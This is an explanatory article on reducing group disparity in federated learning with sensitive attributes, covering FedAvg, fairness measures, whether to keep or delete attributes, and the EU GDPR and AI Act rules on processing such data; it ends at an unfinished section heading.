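# Using sensitive attributes in federated training to reduce group disparity, and the conflict with privacy

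## Federated learning, sensitive attributes and measures of group disparity

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that stays with several separate holders, called clients, which may be hospitals, bank branches or phones. Each client trains the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which merges the results into one shared model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with a view to uses such as photo ranking and keyboard prediction on phones. Hospitals, insurers and banks have since taken an interest because law or commercial secrecy often stops them from pooling their records.

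A model trained this way can still treat groups of people unequally. It may turn down more women than men for loans, or miss more cases of a disease in one ethnic group than in another. The characteristics used to compare such groups, such as sex, race or age, are called sensitive attributes, and the aim of narrowing the differences is called group fairness. Salazar, Araujo and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey on Group Fairness in Federated Learning*, found 231 works on federated learning with fairness or a related word in the title, but only 48 articles, dating from 2020 to March 2025, that dealt specifically with groups. *Federated Learning at the Forefront of Fairness* (2026) lists other meanings of fairness, including client-level fairness, which is comparable performance for each client, and contribution fairness, which is reward in proportion to what a client contributes. Neither guarantees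 group fairness. For example, a diagnostic model can have the same overall accuracy at every hospital but be less accurate for women than for men at each one.

### One round of FedAvg

The standard training method is federated averaging (FedAvg). A model here is a set of numbers (its parameters) that turns a person's features, such as income or blood pressure, into a prediction. Training adjusts the parameters so that the predictions match the known answers, or labels, as closely as possible.

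At the start of round $t$ the server holds the current parameters, $w_t$. It picks some of the clients at random and sends them $w_t$. Each of these clients splits its records into small batches. For every batch it computes the gradient, which is the rate at which the prediction error changes with each parameter, and moves the parameters a short step in the direction that lowers the error. It may go through its whole dataset several times. Client $k$ then returns its adjusted parameters, $w_{t+1}^k$, and the server takes a weighted average:

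$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$, and $n$ is the total across all clients in the sum. Suppose a branch with 900 records returns the value 0.5 for some parameter and a branch with 100 records returns 1.5. The new shared value is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1.5 = 0.6. The server then sends out the averaged model, and the next round begins. *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) puts the usual number of rounds for phone applications between 500 and 10,000.

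The weights depend only on how many records each client holds, so they do not correct for bias. *FairFed* (Ezzeldin, Yan and colleagues, 2021) points out that if training at the largest clients yields a biased model, the average leans toward that bias.

The client sends only its adjusted parameters, or their difference from $w_t$, and a record count for the weighting. The features, labels and sensitive attribute stay on the client. McMahan and colleagues presented this as an application of data minimisation, the principle that one should collect only what a task needs, but did not claim that it provides anonymity. They noted that with a simple text model, an update can reveal exactly which words a user has typed. The European Union's *TechDispatch on Federated Learning* (2025) likewise warns against assuming that the exchanged data or the finished model are anonymous.

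### Organisations and phones

Federations come in two broad kinds. A cross-silo federation links organisations that each hold many people's records; Avent and colleagues give 2 to 100 organisations as typical. A cross-device federation links phones or other personal devices, potentially billions, of which perhaps 50 to 5,000 take part in each round. Silos are almost always reachable and can take part in every round, whereas a phone will probably take part only once. In a cross-device round, 5% or more of the devices drop out before the end because their battery runs low or their connection fails.

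The best-known working systems, such as Google's keyboard, are cross-device. Applications in lending and medical diagnosis are mostly cross-silo, where practice lags behind research. In *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025) interviewed 21 people with experience of cross-silo projects between May and September 2025 and concluded that adoption was still limited. The obstacles were more often trust, contracts and privacy law than algorithms. Researchers therefore tend to study group disparity in simulations, dividing an existing dataset among imaginary clients.

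The two kinds also differ in what a client can learn about groups. A phone usually holds the data of one person, so it usually holds data from one group only. It has nobody to compare its owner with. Ezzeldin and colleagues treat the group gap at such a client as undefined, and methods in which every client corrects its own bias separately have nothing to work on. (The rule of one phone to one person has exceptions: Avent and colleagues observe that it often breaks down, especially outside Western countries.)

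Organisations can be in nearly the same position. A hospital may serve a district where nearly everyone belongs to one ethnic group, a case that motivates *Minimax Demographic Group Fairness in Federated Learning* (2022). In a toy federation of four clients, *AFed* (2025) drew 85% of each client's data from one distribution and the remaining 15% from three others. One client then had so few records from one group that it could hardly correct its model for that group on its own.

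### Three uses of a sensitive attribute

A bank that records its applicants' sex can use this information in three distinct ways, and arguments about "using sex in the model" often go wrong because the speakers mean different ones.

It can make sex a model input. The model then receives the applicant's sex at prediction time, along with income and savings, and may give different predictions for two applicants who differ only in sex.

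It can instead use sex as a training signal. *Privacy-Preserving Federated Learning with Verifiable Fairness Guarantees* (2026) is a clear example. Each record there consists of features $x$, a label $y$ and an attribute $a$, and training minimises

$$\sum_i \frac{m_i}{M}\, L_i(\theta) + \lambda\, \Omega_{\text{fair}}(\theta; D_1, \dots, D_n)$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters, $D_i$ for the dataset of client $i$, $m_i$ for the number of records in it and $M$ for the total. The left-hand part is the ordinary prediction error $L_i$, averaged over clients as in FedAvg. The right-hand part is a penalty that grows with the disparity between groups, and the number $\lambda$ sets how heavily it counts. Computing the penalty takes everybody's $a$, but the finished model takes only $x$. A constraint on the permitted disparity does similar work, and so does reweighing, which gives training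 records different weights so that group and label become statistically independent.

Or the bank can keep sex out of the model and its training, and use it only to measure disparity. After the model makes its predictions, an auditor sorts them by sex and compares the rates.

Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, distinguished using a sensitive attribute as a model input from using it as a training signal, with reference to American employment law. They defined treatment disparity as formally treating members of different groups differently, and impact disparity as a difference in outcomes between groups, even without intent. Many methods aim to remove impact disparity without treatment disparity by using the attribute in training and withholding it at prediction. Lipton and colleagues tested this approach on a simulated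 dataset in which past hiring had depended only on work experience, which averaged about 5 years for women and 11 for men. A model trained toward equal hiring rates, without sex as an input, used hair length as a proxy for sex. It rejected some short-haired women whom an ordinary model would have selected, and helped some long-haired men.

Papers on federated learning do not keep the uses apart in any uniform way. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Mitigating Group Bias in Federated Learning*, count the sensitive attribute as one of the predictors, so it is an input and a training signal at once. In *LoGoFair* (2025) the phrase "attribute-aware" describes a classifier that takes the attribute as an input. More often the question of interest is what happens in training, and for that a developer who holds the attribute has three options:

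| Training option | Is the attribute a model input? | Does it correct disparity in training? | Does measuring the gap require it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attribute-aware | Depends on the method | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness-unaware | Yes | No | Yes |
| Attribute-dropped | No | No | Yes |

Attribute-aware training uses the attribute to reduce disparity, through record weights, a penalty or a constraint. Fairness-unaware training aims only for accuracy and leaves the attribute in the data as one more feature. Attribute-dropped training also aims only for accuracy, but the developer deletes the attribute first. Fairness-unaware training is easily confused with "fairness through unawareness", which Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, use to mean deleting the attribute. They call this ineffective because other features often allow a model to predict the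 missing attribute. Such a feature, for example a postcode in a segregated city, is called a proxy.

Comparing fairness-unaware training with attribute-dropped training shows the effect of deleting the attribute. If an experiment compares attribute-aware training only with attribute-dropped training, the result combines this effect with the effect of the correction, and the reader cannot separate them.

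The last column of the table has the same entry in every row. A bank that deletes sex from all its records can no longer tell whether the deletion reduced the disparity between men and women.

### Measures of disparity

Let $\hat{Y}=1$ stand for a favourable prediction, such as approval of a loan, and $Y=1$ for a favourable correct label, such as repayment. Let $A=0$ mark the disadvantaged group and $A=1$ the advantaged one. Ezzeldin and colleagues define the two most common measures as subtractions in that order. The statistical parity difference compares the rates of favourable predictions:

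$$\text{SPD} = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1)$$

The equal opportunity difference compares true positive rates, that is, the rates of favourable predictions among people whose correct label is favourable:

$$\text{EOD} = \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=0, Y=1) - \Pr(\hat{Y}=1 \mid A=1, Y=1)$$

Zero is parity in both. A negative value means that the disadvantaged group does worse, and a positive value means that it does better.

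Equalised odds, which Hardt and colleagues introduced together with equal opportunity, is the stricter condition. It requires groups to have equal true positive rates and equal false positive rates. The false positive rate is the share of people with an unfavourable correct label who receive a favourable prediction. Exact equality is rare, so *The Cost of Local and Global Fairness in Federated Learning* (2025) defines the condition with a tolerance between 0 and 1, which the difference between groups must not exceed for any value of the label. The equalised odds gap is the smallest tolerance that a model meets. For a yes-or-no label, this is the larger of the absolute differences in true positive rate and false positive rate.

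Many federated papers drop the sign from the other two measures as well. *GuardFed* (2025) reports absolute values and describes them as widely used in the field. Without the sign, an overcorrection can look like no change. If a correction moves the statistical parity difference from −0.10 to +0.10, the absolute value stays at 0.10.

The measures can also conflict. Suppose 100 women and 100 men apply for loans, and 30 of the women and 60 of the men would repay. A perfect model approves exactly those 90 people. Its equal opportunity difference and equalised odds gap are zero, but its statistical parity difference is 0.30 − 0.60 = −0.30. To reach statistical parity with the same number of loans, the bank must approve 45 people from each group. Even if it chooses the best applicants in each group, it lends to 15 women who will default and refuses 15 men who would have repaid. The true positive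 rate is then 100% for women and 75% for men, so the equal opportunity difference rises from zero to +0.25.

Hardt and colleagues rejected statistical parity because it rules out a perfectly accurate model whenever the true outcome varies with the group. They added that a bank could satisfy it by choosing applicants carefully in one group and carelessly in the other, as long as it accepts the same percentage of each. Their own measures, however, are only as reliable as the process that produced the labels. If the label is a past hiring decision, a model may have equal true positive rates and still reproduce past prejudice.

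### Local and global fairness

In a federation, each measure has two versions. Local fairness is the gap on one client's data, and global fairness is the gap on all clients' combined data. The two agree when every client's data follow the same distribution. Otherwise they can differ a great deal, as the example of a bank with two branches shows.

| | Men: applied | Men: approved | Women: applied | Women: approved |
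|---|---|---|---|---|
| Branch A | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Branch B | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| Both | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Each branch approves men and women at the same rate, so each has a statistical parity difference of zero. Across the bank, 74% of men and 26% of women get a loan, a difference of −0.48. Wang and colleagues use the same figures for two college departments as an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern found in each part of the data disappears or reverses when the parts are combined.

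The opposite also happens. *Demystifying Local and Global Fairness Trade-offs in Federated Learning* (Hamman and Dutta, 2023) gives an example of two clients with the same mix of men and women. The model approves only the men at one and only the women at the other. The model discriminates completely at each client, yet men and women have equal approval rates overall.

Hamman and Dutta explain both cases by measuring disparity as the amount of information, in bits, that the decision provides about the applicant's sex. Global disparity is the sum of a unique part, which the decision provides whichever client made it, and a redundant part, which the client's identity also provides. Local disparity is the sum of the same unique part and a masked part, which is available only from the decision and the client's identity together. In the two-branch bank, global disparity is about 0.17 bits, all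 of it redundant, because the decision is related to the applicant's sex only through the branch. No correction inside a branch can remove this disparity, since neither branch has a local gap to correct.

Wang and colleagues proved that a global gap of any size can occur while every local gap is zero, and that the reverse also holds. They also proved a bound that is useful when clients resemble each other. If no local gap exceeds $\alpha$, the global gap is at most $\alpha + \beta$, where $\beta$ measures how far the ratio between the groups at any client departs from the overall ratio. For the two branches $\beta$ is 8, which makes the bound useless because no gap can exceed 1. If one branch had received 52 men and 48 women and the other the reverse, $\beta$ would be about 0.08, and equal treatment within each branch would have kept the overall gap within about 8 percentage points.

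Whether local or global fairness should count depends on the case. Hamman and Dutta give the argument for local fairness, which is that clients deploy the model locally, so applicants encounter it there. But an applicant at branch B may reasonably ask why her branch is so much stricter. If its applicants repay less often, and the bank approves exactly those who will repay, then the equal opportunity difference is zero in each branch and overall, and only statistical parity shows a disparity. If the applicants are alike and branch B is harsher, the harm falls mostly on women, and figures from a single branch will not show this.

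### The conflict with data sharing

Calculating the 48-point gap requires knowing how many men and women applied and how many of each got a loan, at each branch or at least in total across both. The equal opportunity difference also requires the correct labels. Hardt and colleagues observe that all such measures depend only on the joint statistics of prediction, label and group, which for yes-or-no values means eight counts. These counts contain far less information than a customer database, but they still include information about a sensitive attribute. A method that makes corrections throughout training, such as *FairFed*, needs new figures every round.

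Federated learning is designed so that clients need not share their data, but correcting a disparity across clients requires knowledge of the groups in that data. Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2023) write in *Privacy and Fairness in Federated Learning* that the server usually needs to know the distribution of the training data to remove bias, so the clients share more with it and the privacy risk rises. Avent and colleagues describe the same conflict for differential privacy, which adds noise so that no single record has much effect on the output. This noise tends to obscure individual characteristics, while fairness work often requires knowing who belongs to which group. The European Union's guidance calls for both safeguards against bias in the source data and as little exchange of personal data as possible.

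Secure aggregation eases the difficulty by letting the server learn the sum of the clients' counts without seeing any single client's count. Without this or similar protection, even a count can reveal information about individuals. Only ten women applied at branch A, so anyone who learns that eight of them got a loan knows a good deal about each woman.

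## Deciding whether to keep or delete the sensitive attribute

Deleting the sensitive attribute, an approach called fairness through unawareness, rests on the intuition that a model cannot discriminate on information it never receives. *AI Fairness Beyond Complete Demographics* (2025) gives the example of an employer who leaves gender and ethnicity out of résumés. Some areas of medicine are also removing race from risk assessments. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a physician welcomes new guidelines for predicting heart disease and describes how awkward it was to guess or ask a patient's race.

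Deleting the sensitive attribute can fail to reduce group disparity in two ways. Other features may act as proxies for the attribute, or a feature may relate to the outcome differently in each group, so that a model trained without the attribute applies the wrong relationship to some groups.

### When proxies replace the attribute

Suppose a bank trains a model on the past decisions of its loan officers, who approved 70 of 100 applicants from the ethnic majority and 30 of 100 equally creditworthy applicants from a minority. Of the majority applicants, 80 lived in the north of the town and 20 in the south, while 20 of the minority applicants lived in the north and 80 in the south. The bank deletes ethnicity and keeps only the postcode.

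The officers approved 62 of 100 applicants in the north (56 majority and 6 minority) and 38 of 100 in the south (14 majority and 24 minority). A model that approves everyone whose predicted chance of approval is above one half will approve the whole north and refuse the whole south. So 80% of the majority and 20% of the minority get a loan, a statistical parity difference of −0.60, compared with −0.40 for the officers' decisions.

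Deleting ethnicity reduced the disparity here. With ethnicity as an input, the same model would have approved every majority applicant and no minority applicant, a difference of −1.00. But even without ethnicity, the model's decisions are still more unequal than the human decisions it learned from.

Proxies are often less obvious than a postcode. *Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) calls the problem redundant encoding and points out that it can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows about it. In the paper's Facebook example, deleting the fields for a user's sex and sexual interests would almost certainly not conceal that a man was gay, because his friendships reveal it.

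In *Why Removing Features Isn't Enough*, Mervič (2023) compared deleting the sensitive attribute with reweighing on Adult, a standard set of American census records for predicting income. Deletion had little effect on the predictions for each group, whereas reweighing brought the groups' rates of favourable predictions much closer together. Deletion changed so little because the remaining features predicted sex with high accuracy and because sex was one of the least important inputs to begin with.

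If proxies are the problem, a developer might try to remove every trace of the attribute. *Is invariance all you need for algorithmic fairness?* (Parikh, Petersen and colleagues, 2026) tested this on five tabular datasets and two chest X-ray tasks, using models that did not take the attribute as an input. To measure how much of the attribute remained, the researchers used a second classifier to recover it from a model's internal calculations. They scored this classifier by its AUROC, the probability that it scores a random member of one class above a random member of the other (0.5 is chance, 1 is perfect). On a version of Adult in which they had enlarged the income difference between groups, the AUROC for an ordinary model was 0.93.

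Forcing those calculations to have the same distribution in both groups reduced the gap in favourable predictions on Adult from 0.40 to 0.04. But the AUROC for predicting income fell from 0.89 to 0.79, and the equalised odds gap widened from 0.28 to 0.40. The equalised odds gap widened on four of the five tabular datasets but narrowed on both X-ray tasks, with almost no loss of accuracy on the X-ray tasks.

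The loss follows from a mathematical bound. If a model satisfies statistical parity, the error rates in the two groups must add up to at least the difference between the groups' true rates. The earlier loan example at statistical parity, with 15 wrong decisions per 100 people in each group, meets this bound exactly, since 0.15 + 0.15 = 0.60 − 0.30.

Parikh and colleagues got better results with a milder technique, which equalised the calculations only among people with the same label. On Adult, the equalised odds gap fell to 0.08 and the AUROC fell only to 0.86. They recommend limiting the traces of the attribute to those needed for accurate prediction. Both techniques use the attribute during training, so a developer who has already deleted it cannot apply either.

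### When a feature changes its meaning

The second failure can occur even if the labels are fair. For example, an employer might have applications from 100 men and 100 women, with 40 suitable applicants in each group. The women have fewer years of experience than equally able men because more of them have taken leave to raise children. In simplified numbers, the suitable men have ten years of experience and the other men have six, while the suitable women have six and the other women have two.

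| Years of experience | Suitable men | Unsuitable men | Suitable women | Unsuitable women | Share suitable |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100% |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 40 | 0 | 40% |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0% |

A model that has both sex and experience gets every case right, because it can accept women with six years of experience and reject men with the same experience. Without sex, the model cannot distinguish between the 100 applicants with six years, and it rejects them all because only 40 are suitable. It hires 40 men and no women. The equal opportunity difference goes from zero to −1.00 solely because sex was deleted.

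In *Ignorance isn't bliss*, Reid and O'Callaghan built a less extreme simulation of this kind for the Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation. About a third of the simulated applicants were women, who tended to have less experience for social reasons. A standard model with gender and experience as inputs predicted past hiring decisions with 77% accuracy, and 27% of the people it selected were women. Deleting gender reduced accuracy to 74% and the share of women selected to 17%.

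The first model gave men a lower score than women with the same experience, which offset men's longer careers. The second model could not do this without gender as an input. Neither model included any correction for disparity, so the change comes only from deleting gender. But Reid and O'Callaghan chose the relationship between gender and experience themselves, and they caution that deleting the sensitive attribute may make outcomes more equal on other data.

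Dwork and colleagues described the same failure in 2011. In their example, one group's culture steers its most talented students toward engineering, while another's steers them toward finance. An employer who recruits economists without knowing each applicant's group will get the most talented members of the second group and weaker members of the first, even if it hires equal proportions of both.

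Their paper is the origin of the principle that opposes deletion. It requires similar treatment for any two people who are similar for the purpose of the task:

$$D(M(x), M(y)) \le d(x, y)$$

Here $d(x,y)$ is the distance between persons $x$ and $y$ for that task, $M(x)$ is the set of probabilities the classifier gives to each outcome for $x$, and $D$ measures the difference between two such sets. The "awareness" in the title refers to the distance $d$ and not necessarily to use of the sensitive attribute, though a sensible distance may depend on that attribute. In the hiring example, a woman with six years of experience is close to a man with ten, and working this out requires knowing their sex. The weak point is obtaining $d$. Dwork and colleagues suggested that a regulator might impose it or a civil rights organisation might propose it, but they admitted that justifying its availability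 was among the hardest parts of their approach.

A feature in medical records can mean something different for one group because clinicians record it less reliably for that group. Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024), in *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, studied 77,836 adults in the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. A reported family history of colorectal cancer raised the odds of developing the disease within ten years by 80% among White participants and by 2%, indistinguishable from no effect, among Black participants. Black participants were more likely not to know their family history, so the absence of a reported case was weaker evidence that their risk was low.

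A model without race has to use one figure for everybody, in this case 26%. It underestimated the risk of Black participants, who made up 66.1% of the half of the sample it ranked as most at risk. Adding race as an input raised their share to 74.4%. Overall accuracy barely changed, with AUROC rising from 0.606 to 0.613, so anyone looking only at AUROC would have missed the change in who might get screening.

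Adding race does not narrow every gap, however. *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence* (Khor, Haupt and colleagues, 2023) compares models with and without race in 4,230 patients followed after surgery. Each model flagged patients whose predicted risk of recurrence was at least 5%. The model without race missed 12.0% of recurrences among Hispanic patients and 3.1% among White patients. Adding race changed these rates to 9.2% and 7.9%, but the difference in false positive rates between the best and worst groups rose from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points. Khor and colleagues considered a missed recurrence far worse than an unnecessary test, which favours including race. Someone more worried about unnecessary tests could prefer to leave it out.

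### Using the attribute in training and hiding it at prediction

The argument of Lipton and colleagues against this middle course turns on how much the other features reveal about the attribute.

Suppose the other features $x$ reveal a person's sex $z$ completely, so that $z = g(x)$ for some function $g$. Then hiding the attribute changes only the form of the rule, because the model can replace any rule $f(x, z)$ that uses sex openly with $f(x, g(x))$, which makes the same decisions.

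If the sensitive attribute is deleted and the remaining features reveal it only partly, as hair length did in the earlier simulation, a model trained with a fairness constraint favours people who resemble the disadvantaged group. Lipton and colleagues showed this with about 9,000 applications to a master's programme in computer science. Men and women had been admitted at nearly equal rates, so the researchers simulated discrimination by changing a quarter of the women's acceptances to rejections. They then trained an ordinary model and one with a fairness constraint meant to help women, neither with sex as an input. In the test data, the constrained model rejected 43 applicants whom the ordinary model had accepted. Five of them were women whose other characteristics were more typical of male applicants.

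Keeping the sensitive attribute can also make decisions more accurate. Suppose a university has decided what share of each group to admit. The most accurate way to meet those shares is to rank the members of each group by their probability of being qualified and admit from the top, which amounts to setting a separate threshold for each group. A model without access to the attribute cannot do better than this, and it does worse whenever it admits a weaker candidate over a stronger one in the same group.

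On five public datasets, Lipton and colleagues compared such thresholds with a hidden-attribute method at the same accuracy. Their measure was the disadvantaged group's selection rate divided by the other group's, so 100% is parity. On the census income data, the ratio was 52.9% with thresholds, 29% with the hidden-attribute method, and 31% with an ordinary model. On the other four, it was about 100% with thresholds and between 69% and 102% with the hidden-attribute method.

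*Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective* (2020) adds the concern that if a deployed rule rewards irrelevant proxies, people may respond in ways that increase the injustice the rule was supposed to reduce.

The proof assumes the university knows each applicant's true probability of being qualified. It covers equal selection rates, and Lipton and colleagues note that it does not directly apply to equal opportunity. Separate thresholds are the most visible form of treatment disparity, which the law may forbid.

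*Assessing the Role of Sensitive Attributes in Adversarial Debiasing*, a University of São Paulo study by Minatel, Parmezan and colleagues, seems at first to contradict them. The method it examines trains two neural networks against each other. The first predicts the label, and the second, called the adversary, predicts the sensitive attribute from the first one's prediction. Training rewards the first network for being accurate while making the adversary fail. Minatel and colleagues tested the method on 23 datasets, with and without the attribute among the first network's inputs.

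Leaving out the sensitive attribute gave better results on average. The F1 score, a measure of accuracy that here gives both labels equal weight, was 0.894 without the attribute and 0.813 with it. The ratio between the groups' rates of positive predictions, where 1 is parity, was 0.715 without the attribute and 0.571 with it. Medical data showed no consistent pattern. Including the attribute improved the model for arrhythmia, worsened the one for diabetes, and made little difference for heart disease.

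The adversary used the attribute in both versions, so this result is not evidence for deleting it from the records. It also doesn't refute Lipton and colleagues, because their proof concerns the best possible rule and this experiment tested one algorithm, mostly at its default settings. The numbers also call for caution. Nine of the 23 datasets come from a single survey of 1,885 people about drug use. The F1 score on a well-known set of credit card records was 0.99, whereas Lipton and colleagues obtained an accuracy of 0.82 with an ordinary model. A score that high suggests that information about the label may have leaked into the inputs.

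### The case for deletion

Deleting the sensitive attribute is easy to do and to explain. An organisation that does not hold the attribute cannot lose it in a data breach, and it faces less legal risk from laws that restrict the attribute's use. In a federation, it also has no group counts to protect from the server.

The benefit lost by deleting the sensitive attribute may be small. *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2023) compared models with and without race on about 18,000 people from an American health survey. The model without race was badly wrong for some groups. For example, about 2% of Asian patients with an estimated risk of 1% had diabetes. Yet with screening recommended above a risk of 1.5%, both models gave the same recommendation for 84% of Asian, 93% of White, 96% of Hispanic and 97% of Black patients.

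People whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where the costs and benefits of screening are nearly equal. Assuming a screening costs $100, using race was worth about $1.50 per person on average. The paper concluded that a good reason to avoid race, such as loss of trust in doctors, could outweigh that benefit.

The diabetes result depends on screening being available to everyone who would benefit. If only the riskiest half of the population could be screened, the threshold for screening would rise to about 6%, and the gain for minorities would be roughly ten times as large. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) likewise found that race may matter more when a model is used for rationing. Jobs and university places are also scarce, so the reassuring figures for diabetes may not apply to them.

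Including the attribute can also make predictions worse for some groups. In *When Personalization Harms Performance*, Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022) trained a model to detect sleep apnoea in 1,152 patients. Adding sex and age group lowered the overall error on the training data from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error for women over 60 from 19.3% to 21.9% and for men under 30 from 23.9% to 26.7%. A simple model like this adds one adjustment for being female and another for being old, and the sum can be wrong for older women. On four of six clinical datasets, the standard version of such a model made predictions significantly less accurate for at least one group.

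Removing a sensitive attribute can correct an error when the adjustment for it has a poor basis, as it did with a formula for kidney function. For years, doctors in the United States used a version that raised the estimates of Black patients by about 16%, on the conjecture that they had more muscle. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction* recounts that this made their kidneys appear healthier than they were and delayed both diagnosis and eligibility for transplants.

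### When each choice is reasonable

Whether to keep the sensitive attribute depends largely on whether the labels are trustworthy. In the loan example, the labels reflected prejudice, and giving ethnicity to an ordinary model produced the worst result. In the hiring example, the labels were correct, and deleting the sensitive attribute created the disparity.

Using the attribute as an input makes sense if the labels are sound, the law allows it, and an important feature means different things in different groups. The case for using it is stronger when the decision allocates a scarce resource. The developer should still check that every group gains, including combinations such as older women. Suriyakumar and colleagues suggest using the model without the attribute for any group that does not gain.

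If the labels reflect past prejudice, or the law forbids using the sensitive attribute to make predictions, it is more reasonable to keep it out of the inputs and use it only to correct the training. Lipton and colleagues found that this loses some accuracy and treats people within the same group unequally. A developer can look for the unequal treatment by checking which members of the disadvantaged group the correction has harmed.

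Deleting the attribute completely is reasonable if a trial shows that it changes few decisions and that no group is noticeably worse off without it, and if a leak would do serious damage, as with HIV status. The trial requires the attribute for at least a sample of people. In a federation, one client's results may not apply to the others, whose groups and records differ. Suriyakumar and colleagues therefore recommend collecting race to measure performance even where the model does not use it, and telling people that this is the purpose.

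## Obtaining the attribute lawfully

Before a client uses a sensitive attribute, the project must establish which legal rules cover the attribute and what allows that client to collect it or reuse a copy it already holds. The project must also establish whether this permission covers model inputs and training or only measurement, and what may leave the client. The answers can differ between clients in the same federation. British hospitals routinely record ethnicity, but France's Constitutional Council ruled in 2007 that studies of diversity may not rest on ethnic origin or race, so a French partner may hold no ethnicity data.

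### The European ban and its exceptions

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, any use of personal data needs one of the six legal grounds in Article 6, such as consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. Article 9 also bans the processing of "special categories" of data unless an exception applies. These are data revealing racial or ethnic origin, political opinions, religious or philosophical beliefs, or trade union membership; genetic data; biometric data used to identify someone; and data about health, sex life or sexual orientation.

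Sex and age are not special categories of data under the GDPR. A Spanish bank can compare its approval rates for men and women on an ordinary Article 6 ground, but it needs an Article 9 exception to compare rates across ethnic groups. Experiments that use sex as the sensitive attribute therefore model the easier legal case, at least in Europe.

The ban also covers inferring the attribute instead of asking for it. In a 2022 Lithuanian case, the EU's Court of Justice held that publishing the name of an official's partner counted as processing special category data, because the name could indirectly reveal sexual orientation. The same reasoning would likely apply to a bank that infers ethnicity from surnames.

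Van Bekkum and Zuiderveen Borgesius (2023), in *Using sensitive data to prevent discrimination by artificial intelligence*, concluded that in many circumstances the exceptions do not allow sensitive data to be used to check an AI system for discrimination. Explicit consent is the most obvious exception, but it has to be freely given, and a job applicant may fear being rejected for refusing. Another exception covers substantial public interest, but only where a specific law provides for it, as the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence, now does.

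### The AI Act's permission to correct bias

As enacted in 2024, Article 10(5) of the AI Act allowed providers of high-risk systems to process special category data to detect and correct bias. A provider develops a system and puts it on the market or into service, while a deployer uses it. High-risk systems include credit scoring systems, recruitment systems and many medical devices.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, replaced this permission with a wider one. Parliament approved the regulation on 16 June 2026, and the Council, which represents the member states, approved it on 29 June (Council of the EU, 2026). The regulation deletes Article 10(5) and adds Article 4a, which keeps the permission for providers of high-risk systems and extends it to deployers of those systems and to providers and deployers of all other AI systems and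 models (full text in Future of Life Institute, *Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026).

These additional users must meet the same conditions as before. The bias they are looking for must also be likely to affect health and safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a does not oblige them to look for it. The European Union explains in the preamble that it made the extension because deployers can also cause bias, and because systems outside the high-risk category can do similar damage, for example by scoring applications for public permits.

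The extension matters for federations because the server's operator is often the provider, while the clients hold the records. Under the old text, a bank that only used the shared model had no permission of its own to process its customers' ethnicity for this purpose, but it can now have that permission as a deployer. The position of a hospital that helps train a model but never uses it is less clear, because Article 4a covers only providers and deployers.

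The Commission had first proposed something looser. A Council of the EU document describes the proposal as letting providers and deployers of all AI systems process such data "with the appropriate safeguards". In January 2026 the EU's data protection authorities asked the legislators to keep the requirement of strict necessity and to limit the scope clearly, as Mondaq's *EDPB EDPS issue joint opinion on simplifying AI rule implementation* recounts. The adopted text requires strict necessity from everyone, along with six conditions:

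| Condition in Article 4a | Consequence for a client in a federation |
|---|---|
| (a) Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job effectively | The client must consider alternatives first, such as an audit on synthetic records |
| (b) Technical limits on reuse, and state-of-the-art security and privacy measures | Omitting an available protection, such as secure aggregation, becomes hard to justify |
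| (c) Strict, documented control of access | Only authorised staff, under a duty of confidentiality, may see the attribute |
| (d) No transfer to other parties and no access by them | Clients cannot pool their ethnicity records; model updates and group counts are a doubtful case |
| (e) Deletion once the client has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first | A later audit may require collecting the attribute again |
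| (f) Written reasons why the processing was strictly necessary and other data would not do | Each client responsible for processing needs its own record |

Together, the conditions are well suited to measuring a gap, and to a training penalty that the client computes from ethnicity before deleting it. They are poorly suited to a model that takes ethnicity as an input, because the bank would need the ethnicity of every future applicant and could hardly delete it when the correction is complete. Permission to process the attribute also doesn't allow the bank to treat people differently because of it, since EU equality law applies separately. In 2011 the Court of Justice struck down a rule that had let insurers charge men and women different prices.

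Article 4a already applies, because the regulation entered into force on 27 July 2026 and the article belongs to a chapter of the AI Act that applied before then. The duties for high-risk systems begin later, on 2 December 2027 for uses such as lending and recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. If the permission had stayed in Article 10, the legislators would have postponed it along with those duties. The European Union moved it so that providers could lawfully start correcting bias before the duties begin.

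### The separate proposal to amend the GDPR

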